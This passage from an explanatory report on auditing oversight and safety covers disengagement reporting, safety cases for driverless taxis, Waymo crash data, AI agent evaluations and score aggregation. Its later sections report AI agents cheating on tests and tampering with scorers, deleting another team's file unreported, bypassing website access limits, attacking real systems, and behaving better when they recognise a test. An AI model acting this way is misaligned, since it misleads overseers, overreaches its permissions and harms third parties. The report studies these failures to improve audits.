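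### Why California dropped its disengagement counts

For years, the best-known public figures on human intervention came from California, where companies testing autonomous vehicles had to report every disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because of a detected failure or because safe operation required it. Journalists and companies often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. In February, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026) published a report covering more than 9 million test miles.

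Ranking companies by disengagements was misleading because the count depended on the driver and the route as well as the car. A cautious test driver who took over at the first sign of trouble made the company look worse, while a driver who failed to notice a hazard added nothing to the count. A company could also improve its figure by testing on empty suburban roads. If one company reports 5 disengagements in 100,000 miles of motorway and another reports 50 in 100,000 miles of city traffic, the figures do not show which has the better car.

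The count was also flawed as a measure of control because it recorded interventions but not when someone should have intervened, so nobody could calculate a detection rate from it. It did not show whether the driver had acted in time, either.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped the requirement because it gave no meaningful insight into safety and counted precautionary and routine interventions. The new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, require reports of system failures instead. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving and leads the test driver to take over. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists vehicle immobilisations and hard braking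 as two other new measures. Inside Global Tech notes that reporting duties vary with the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver.

These measures suit driverless cars better, since a car that blocks a junction until someone moves it has clearly been out of its operator's control for a while. But companies may disagree about what counts as a malfunction, and they had asked for the change partly to avoid burdensome reports. Failures that the test driver does not notice may also still go unreported. The new figures should give a better picture of the technology's reliability, but a regulator would still need drills to find out how well people can intervene. Crash rates measure safety, which is a separate matter.

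### Do oversight rules give false assurance?

Ben Green doubts that rules on human oversight achieve much. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, since they defer to wrong outputs, override correct ones and often make the results no better. Green also argues that relying on them anyway does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can point to the human in the loop, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on an overseer who had little chance of preventing it.

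Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review that justification before the agency went ahead.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed but think Green's conclusion is too pessimistic. They cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors, and others that identify what helps operators do so. In one design, the software narrows the options to a set that contains the right answer with a guaranteed minimum probability. The person chooses from this set, unless it has only one answer, in which case the software decides alone. On certain tasks, people who chose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

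Much of the disagreement depends on whether poor oversight comes from fixed limits of human attention or from badly designed jobs. An older experiment supports the second explanation to some extent. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. People detected about 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when it varied, which gave them a reason to keep watching. Employers can also change the workload. *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green himself as observing that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

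Gaube and colleagues intend their framework to make oversight work, but they concede to Green that people are poor at long periods of passive monitoring, that explanations don't reliably help, and that the mere presence of an overseer can create an illusion of control. They add that relying on AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. The two sides differ less over auditing than over policy. Both would want evidence that a particular arrangement works, and wouldn't accept an overseer's job title as that evidence. Green's objection is strongest against laws that require a human to be present, and weakest against a regulator that demands a measured detection rate and forbids the system when the rate is too low.

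### When agents act faster than people can review

Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with 200 software agents, each making 30 decisions an hour. An overseer who spends two minutes on each decision can review 30 an hour, so checking all 6,000 would take 200 people. With five overseers, the bank can check 2.5 percent of the decisions. If they pick decisions at random and detect 40 percent of the faults in them, they stop 1 percent of all faults. More training can raise this to 2.5 percent at most.

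Companies that build AI have already reached more extreme ratios. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calculate from Anthropic's published figures that automated monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week. After software filters and summarises the flags, people review about 50 records, at most about one in a million of all records, flagged or not. Those 50 are presumably among the most suspicious, so we can't tell from the ratio alone how many serious problems people miss. Pistillo and colleagues also report that automated monitoring has gaps and sometimes fails.

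They propose two measures that an auditor could use. The first is an end-to-end miss rate, the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. If monitors flag 90 percent of the flaws, and reviewers see half of those flags and recognise 80 percent of the flaws they see, then monitors and reviewers together catch 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36 percent, and miss 64 percent. A test of the monitors alone would have shown a 90 percent catch rate.

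The second measure is the time from an agent's action to the repair, which includes the delays before a monitor flags the action, a person reviews it, and someone fixes the problem. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. Judged only by the time to first response, this would have looked like a success. A surge of flags can lengthen all three delays. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although a company would surely add reviewers in an emergency.

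The amount of human review needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the difference in staffing needs.

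Article 14 requires effective oversight in proportion to risk and autonomy. It does not require a person to approve every step, but a human reviewer who can't keep up is not sufficient. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that some fear the article may be "fundamentally incompatible" with agents, because their purpose is to act independently, but this probably overstates the conflict. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and suggest containment, meaning limits that people set before the system starts work.

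The bank could let its agents approve loans up to €5,000 and require a signature for anything larger, with the payment system enforcing the limit. The auditor would submit larger loans without a signature and check that the payment system rejects every one, including a €20,000 loan that an agent has split into four. She would also plant flawed proposals among those awaiting a signature and count how many the officer refuses. Pistillo and colleagues recommend the same test for decisions that AI companies reserve for people, such as deploying a new model. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review agents' work at those companies.

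## Safety and how risk claims are tested

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm in the conditions of use. People who can stop a machine in time reduce that risk, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so a pedestrian who steps out in front of it depends on the taxi alone. Its maker has to show beforehand that it is safe enough, and a test drive can't show this because the accidents that matter most may happen once in many millions of miles. Auditors therefore examine the maker's reasons for expecting few accidents, and later compare that expectation with the accidents that occur.

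### One claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence such as test results and calculations, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Britain has required offshore oil operators to write safety cases since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 people.

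Suppose the maker of an invented taxi claims that it will stop for any pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing, at speeds up to 30 miles per hour. That is too broad to test directly, so the safety case divides it into three smaller claims:

1. The taxi's software recognises a pedestrian at least 30 metres away.
2. The brakes engage within half a second of that.
3. The brakes then reduce the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second, even on a wet road.

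The argument is a calculation of stopping distance. At 30 miles per hour, the taxi covers 13.4 metres per second, so it travels 6.7 metres in the half second before the brakes engage. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it then needs 13.4² ÷ (2 × 5), or about 18 metres, to stop. The total is about 25 metres, which is less than 30 metres. The evidence would be recognition tests, timing logs and braking trials on a wet track.

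An assessor tries to think of a situation in which all three smaller claims are true and the taxi still hits someone. For example, a parked van might hide the pedestrian until the taxi is 15 metres away, so that no one is in view to recognise at 30 metres. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. The maker could answer it with a fourth claim, that the taxi slows to 22 miles per hour (10 metres per second) wherever something blocks its view of a crossing. It would then stop in exactly 15 metres on a wet road, so the assessor would probably ask for a lower speed to leave some margin.

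Safety cases go wrong when the people writing them set out to confirm what they already believe. A Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recently completed safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They left many hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser endorsed the result without checking it properly.

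### The standards behind the argument

Four documents cover most of what a safety case for the taxi would need. Three are standards and the fourth is a published method.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a loose camera cable. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid that harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Driverless taxis tend to get the stricter levels because they have no driver to intervene. A typical target at level D is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation.

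ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in a vehicle when nothing is broken. Low sun may blind a working camera, or the software may mistake a person carrying a large mirror for part of the street. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Makers have to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example by driving in new places and varying conditions in simulation. Nobody can list what remains unknown, so the assessor has to judge whether the search was thorough and whether it was still finding new hazards when it ended.

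Neither standard gives much detail on software that learns from examples. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, fills part of that gap. It has six stages: defining the learned component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the safety argument. For the pedestrian detector, developers would use the first two stages to turn "stop at crossings" into a requirement such as recognising 99.99 percent of pedestrians at 30 metres. In the data stage, they would have to justify the mix of children, wheelchair users, rain and darkness in the training images. They must not see the images used for verification, because they could then tune the model to them.

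UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists topics the case has to address, including sensors, maintenance and road users who behave badly, along with pitfalls to consider. The maker has to propose and defend the number of test miles and the acceptable accident rate, because the standard prescribes neither. The maker then has to track measurements in service that would reveal a false assumption. If the taxi's safety case assumes that the software loses sight of a pedestrian less than once in 10,000 encounters, the maker has to keep counting how often this happens on the road.

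| Document | What it covers for the taxi | What an independent assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The camera or brake computer fails | Whether the hazard ratings are honest; what happens when someone unplugs the camera |
| ISO 21448 | Everything works, but the taxi misjudges the scene | Which conditions the maker searched, and what the latest searches found |
| AMLAS | The detector learned from unsuitable examples | Whether the verification images were really separate, and who is missing from them |
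| UL 4600 | The whole argument has a gap | Whether each claim has evidence for the current software, and whether measurements in service still agree with it |

An assessor who finds all this in order can report that the maker has a sound argument and followed a recognised process. The assessment does not measure how often the taxi will hit someone, which takes a lot of driving to find out.

### How much testing a claim needs

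If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can rule out any p that would have made such a result very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5 percent, the highest failure rate that remains credible satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

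p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 test runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that a self-driving taxi's detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000, the maker would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The encounters must also be independent and resemble those the taxi will have in service. Three hundred frames from one video of one pedestrian are closer to a single trial than to 300.

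Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

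That requirement assumes no deaths, which is the most favourable case. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent requires data on roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. It is also unclear whether miles driven before a major software update still count.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish that autonomous cars were safe before they went on sale. Companies can partly get around this by counting less serious events. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates shows up much sooner, but a system that prevents minor injuries could in principle still be bad at preventing fatal ones.

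### Waymo's crash record

The most evidence comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

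| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts here are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The last column approximates them by applying the exact Poisson interval, a standard method for rare events, to the counts and treating the human figure as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on three crashes.

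Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, it drove 67.1 million miles, which puts the upper limit on its crash rate at 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the upper limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo could therefore still be no safer than human drivers in Atlanta.

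The advantage also depends on the kind of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with a reported injury where human drivers would have had 404. In rear-end crashes the figures were 88 and 169, a much smaller difference.

Waymo had almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, and it groups them with serious injuries.

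### Is the human benchmark fair?

The most common criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, as well as people in old cars with poor brakes. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses the age of the car. It found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for those in cars from 2018 to 2021. There is still no good figure comparing the taxis with careful human drivers.

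Several adjustments to the benchmark also deserve an auditor's attention.

- **Unreported crashes.** People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
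- **Location.** Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This is reasonable, since dense areas have more crashes, but it makes the benchmark depend on a model. Waymo publishes the mileage by area, so outsiders can redo the calculation.
- **Conditions.** The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, and none of the cities gets much snow. It does not adjust for time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' restriction to urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.
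- **Units.** A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts vehicles on both sides, and a critic who compared its rate with the 1.9 would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

These objections limit where the result applies, but they are far from overturning it. Even if the true human crash rate were half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had about 64 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The evidence is strong that they injure fewer people than average drivers on these streets, but it is weak or absent for deaths, freeways and winter driving.

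Waymo chose the method, and its own researchers wrote much of the peer-reviewed work behind it. But the crash data come from reports that federal rules require, and Waymo publishes a list of the crashes that anyone can match against the government's records. Waymo also says an independent third party audited its remote assistance, in which staff advise a car in ambiguous situations, and found that it follows industry best practice. The audit is useful evidence about remote assistance, but it doesn't confirm the crash figures or the rest of the safety case.

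Waymo says it uses its safety case, not the crash comparison, to decide whether each software release is "safe enough". It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process worked. This is sensible because crashes reveal some hazards too late. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, a problem that would have shown up in an injury rate only after a car had hit a child.

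### Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour in language models

Software agents have no standard unit of use comparable to a mile driven, because their tasks vary so widely. Many of the harms that worry people also have not happened yet. Developers and outside testers therefore rely on constructed tests, which measure either what a model can do or what it tends to do.

Tests of dangerous abilities measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its latest models, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the ability. A model that can do something dangerous may still refuse, so testers also measure how well its safeguards work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security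 start-up, reports a 1.4 percent chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰).

Tests of behaviour measure how often a model does something harmful when it has the opportunity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for these tests and acknowledges their limits. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that people designed.

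Cheating can also spoil a test of ability. If a model finds the answer online, the tester may credit it with a skill it doesn't have. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models had to break into simulated systems and find a hidden string of characters. Across 475 runs per model, the share in which the model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese press article on the study. Some models attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the scoring software. In one case, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI and triggered a security alert. AISI staff check the runs by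 hand before publishing results on ability.

Companies have begun to write something like safety cases for these models. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report's narrow scope explicitly excluded harm that people intend and cheating on coding tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can audit such arguments yet. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and a model may score well only because training taught it to do well on that kind of test. An assessor can at least measure the taxi's braking distance, but there is no corresponding measurement for what a model would do with more power than anyone has given it.

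### How often agents cheat

Cheating on ordinary tasks is easier to measure. Gray Swan gives an agent a job in which a shortcut is available and records the share of runs in which the agent takes it. Tampering with the scoring software also counts as cheating. Gray Swan has scored 20 models, and each score is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

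| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance. Small differences are much weaker evidence. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2 to 7.8 percent, is too wide to distinguish it from several of its neighbours. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Five clean runs rule out only a cheating rate above 45 percent for that variant (the 3 ÷ n shortcut is too rough for so few runs, so the full equation is needed). The average over many scenarios is informative, but a buyer who cares about one kind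 of task learns little from five runs of it.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but AI developers also buy private evaluations from it, and it has written rules for handling such conflicts of interest. It keeps the test items secret so that they don't end up in training data and inflate the scores, but this also means outsiders can't judge whether a scenario was fair.

Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating, and both human inspectors and model judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on them by building shortcuts into the tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes one. The method resembles planting faults to test a human overseer. It reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but may miss shortcuts the agent invents.

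### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026, which disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, describes what the company's models did outside such controlled scenarios, when they had access to the live internet during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and the company briefed the White House.

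Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Cases like these show that the behaviour occurs, and clean test results can't disprove that. To estimate how often it occurs, an auditor would also need the number of tasks in which Claude had a comparable opportunity and an estimate of how many cases the company's search missed. Ten known cases in 10,000 opportunities would warrant a very different response from ten in 10 million. These incidents and Gray Swan's 4.1 percent could both be accurate.

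### Why a test rate may not carry over to use

An agent's average result across test scenarios depends on which scenarios the testers chose. A hypothetical agent cheats in 40 percent of runs when it can edit the file that records its results, and never otherwise. If 5 of 25 test scenarios offer that opportunity, its average cheating rate is 8 percent. The same agent would cheat in 0.4 percent of tasks at a company where 1 percent of tasks offer the opportunity, and in 24 percent at a company where 60 percent do. An auditor should therefore ask for results by scenario and weight them by how often each scenario will arise in the agent's work.

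The model behind an agent may also change, and a result for one version is weak evidence about another, even one with nearly the same name. On Gray Swan's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent. Within Google's Gemini 4 family, Neon scored 8.0 percent and Hydrogen 18.6 percent. A customer whose supplier swaps the model is in effect using an untested product, just as a driverless taxi with new software has to build up its safety record again.

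Agents behave differently in groups than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 percent of the others. This undermines the independence that the 3 ÷ n formula requires, so a thousand clean runs by single agents can't bound the failure rate of a thousand agents that read one another's work.

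The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognise tests by having them judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The score was the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at this.

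Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be under evaluation. When the researchers removed these remarks from its written reasoning, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement came from recognising the test. An auditor can't solve this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a possible test, because a model can suspect one without mentioning it, as Anthropic reported of Mythos 5.

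A model may also make the opposite mistake and take a real target for part of an exercise. After incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic edited one transcript to make the situation look less like a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but still attacked, so belief in a simulation was not the whole explanation. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that the models tried to stop the task in some cases.

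Auditors can routinely make this kind of edit, running the same task with and without the clues that suggest a test and reporting both rates. They can also sample an agent's real work, where there is no test to recognise. If reviewers find no cheating in 300 randomly chosen records, the rate is probably below 1 percent, provided they would have noticed every case. If they would have noticed only half, the limit doubles to about 2 percent. Reviewers will probably miss some cases, since in the AISI study neither asking the models whether they had cheated nor reading their reasoning caught every case.

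## Combining component results into one verdict

A buyer choosing between two models of warehouse robot may have six findings on each, including a profile of transparency levels, an overseer's detection rate and an injury rate with a margin of error. Either the auditor or the buyer has to combine these findings into one verdict, and the schemes described so far differ on who does it.

| Form of result | Example | What the buyer learns | What she loses |
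|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on every criterion | ForHumanity | The product met every mandatory requirement | How narrowly it passed, and which of two certified products is better |
| A single score | Foundation Model Transparency Index | Which company ranks higher | Where the points came from, unless she reads the breakdown |
| A profile with no total | IEEE 7001 | The level reached for each group of people | A ready answer, since she has to weigh the levels herself |

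A plain count of points gives more weight to topics with more indicators, whether or not they are more important. The Index has more indicators on downstream matters than on the model itself, so downstream matters count for slightly more. CertifAIEd combines scoring with a pass-or-fail result, using its assessors' scores to decide whether a product receives its mark.

### Letters built from averages

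VDE, Germany's association for electrical engineering, offers a profile in a more familiar format, modelled on the A-to-G energy labels on household appliances (VDE, 2022). *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out the scheme, VDE SPEC 90012. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, which form a tree.

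The five values are transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each value divides into criteria, and each criterion into indicators, which are questions about the product. Each possible answer, called an observable, has a grade from A (fully met) to G (not met at all). For example, human oversight is a criterion under accountability. One of its indicators is whether a person can take over the system quickly. The grade is A if the developer tested the handover across the system's full range of operation, D if it designed a seamless handover but never tested it, and G if it did neither.

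To combine the grades, an assessor turns them into penalty points, from 0 for A to 6 for G, and takes the rounded average. Suppose a supplier gets an A for the operator's interface and a D for its untested handover, and the other questions about oversight don't apply. The average is 1.5, which rounds to 2, so human oversight gets a C.

Some indicators can override the average. A G on a "negative anchor" gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a "positive anchor" gives it an A. For example, a system gets an A for protecting personal data if its data demonstrably include nothing personal, regardless of the other indicators.

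The next level up, where the criteria combine into a value, has no anchors. Accountability has three criteria. If a product gets an A for its development records, an A for its complaint channels and a G for human oversight, the average is (0 + 0 + 6) ÷ 3 = 2, and accountability gets a C. A buyer who sees only that C cannot tell that oversight failed completely.

The report that introduced the VCIO model had recommended a different rule. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) published it for a group of researchers, who compared two ways of combining results. School grades are averaged, so a good test makes up for a bad one. Water quality ratings use minimum requirements, so too much phosphate lowers the rating even if the water contains little salt. The researchers preferred minimum requirements because they considered every indicator necessary. They argued, for example, that checking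 a system for bias is pointless if the company then ignores the results.

They admitted that taking the minimum gives a supplier little reason to improve anything except its weakest point, and suggested adding a plus sign to the grade for extra achievements. Hauschke and Hildebrandt kept the tree but used averages instead of minimums, with one exception. If a product contains several data sets or models, the worst one determines the grade for that indicator.

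### One comparison, three rules

Suppose an auditor scores two systems from 1 to 5 on each of the six components. System A gets 5 on every component except control, where it gets 1. System B gets 4 on all six.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 26 ÷ 6 ≈ 4.33 | 24 ÷ 6 = 4 | A |
| Geometric mean (sixth root of the product) | 3,125^(1/6) ≈ 3.82 | 4,096^(1/6) = 4 | B |
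| Minimum | 1 | 4 | B |

System A is one point ahead on five components and three points behind on control, so it has the higher arithmetic mean even if nobody can stop it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains the standard terms for two kinds of scoring rule. A compensatory rule, such as the mean, lets strength in one dimension offset weakness in another. Under a non-compensatory rule, poor performance on any critical dimension limits the overall result.

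The geometric mean is also compensatory, a criticism that Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) make of power means, the family to which it belongs. If system A's control score rises from 1 to 2, its geometric mean rises to 4.29 and overtakes B's, though a 2 for control may still be alarming. The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the auditor numbers the same five levels from 0 to 4, the geometric mean of A's original scores drops to 0 and B's drops to 3, although neither system has changed.

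Using the minimum score also has faults. A system that scored 1 on all six components would tie with system A, and one assessor's mistake on one component could decide the result.

Another option is to keep the arithmetic mean and give control more weight. If control has weight *w* and the other five share the rest, system A's score is

5 × (1 − w) + 1 × w = 5 − 4w

System B always scores 4, so it wins once *w* exceeds 25 percent. Equal weights give control about 17 percent. The choice of system therefore depends on a few percentage points in a weight that someone has to pick, and testing the systems can't determine the right weight. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) accepts that weights depend on the context and the designer, but argues that designers should declare and justify them in a standard format so that oversight bodies can audit the trade-offs.

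Giving components equal weights doesn't make them count equally. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that scores with different spreads contribute unequally to a total. If every supplier scores 4 or 5 on disclosure but anywhere from 1 to 5 on safety, safety will mostly decide the ranking.

### Averages with a cap

Some schemes average the component scores but cap the result when an essential component fails. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing software agents, gives an agent ten scores and combines them into a weighted total from 0 to 100. If the score for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower, the total cannot exceed 30. The report still lists all ten scores, with a separate confidence value for each.

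The cap prevents the worst kind of compensation, but it makes the total jump at the threshold. With equal weights, an agent that scores 90 on nine modules and 29 on security would average 83.9, but the cap reduces its total to 30. If it scored 30 on security, its total would be 84. A one-point difference in security, which may be within the margin of error, changes the total by 54 points. The designers also had to decide which modules could trigger the cap, and they left out planning and memory.

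### Counting the same evidence twice

A good log file can earn credit under transparency because investigators can read it, under accountability because it identifies who approved what, and under safety because engineers can learn from near misses. If it raises all three scores from 3 to 4, the average of the six components rises by half a point, as much as if the supplier had raised control from 1 to 4. Installing a recorder is probably much cheaper than redesigning the controls, so a supplier who wants a higher average will install the recorder first.

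VDE SPEC 90012 has this problem to some extent. Two indicators under accountability give credit for records of how the developer collected data and trained the model, and a fail-safe log earns further credit under reliability. The analysis of data sets also appears under transparency, with cross-references to related questions under reliability and fairness. Hauschke and Hildebrandt quote the original model, which explicitly allows one indicator to be used for several criteria.

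When one log supports the scores for three components, the overlap does little harm in a profile that lists each score separately. The log may really serve all three purposes, and a reader interested in accountability looks only at that score. In a total, the same log counts three times, and if it later turns out to be incomplete, three scores are wrong at once. An auditor can expose the problem by listing the evidence for each score, then removing the most frequently used item and recalculating. If the total falls sharply, it depended on fewer facts than a reader would assume from the number of components.

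### When one component fails through another

Averaging also treats components as independent, but control depends on accurate information. Suppose a warehouse supervisor stops 90 percent of faults in drills where her screen is correct, but in real emergencies the screen is correct only 60 percent of the time. If she can't stop any faults when the screen is wrong, she will stop 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, of faults in real emergencies. Averaging the two figures gives 75 percent, which overstates how many she would stop.

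Separate audits easily miss this because each can be accurate about its own component. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that most of the papers it collected evaluated principles one at a time. To catch the problem, an auditor has to identify the assumptions behind each result. If the control test used a working screen, the auditor should lower its score when the information audit shows that the screen is often wrong.

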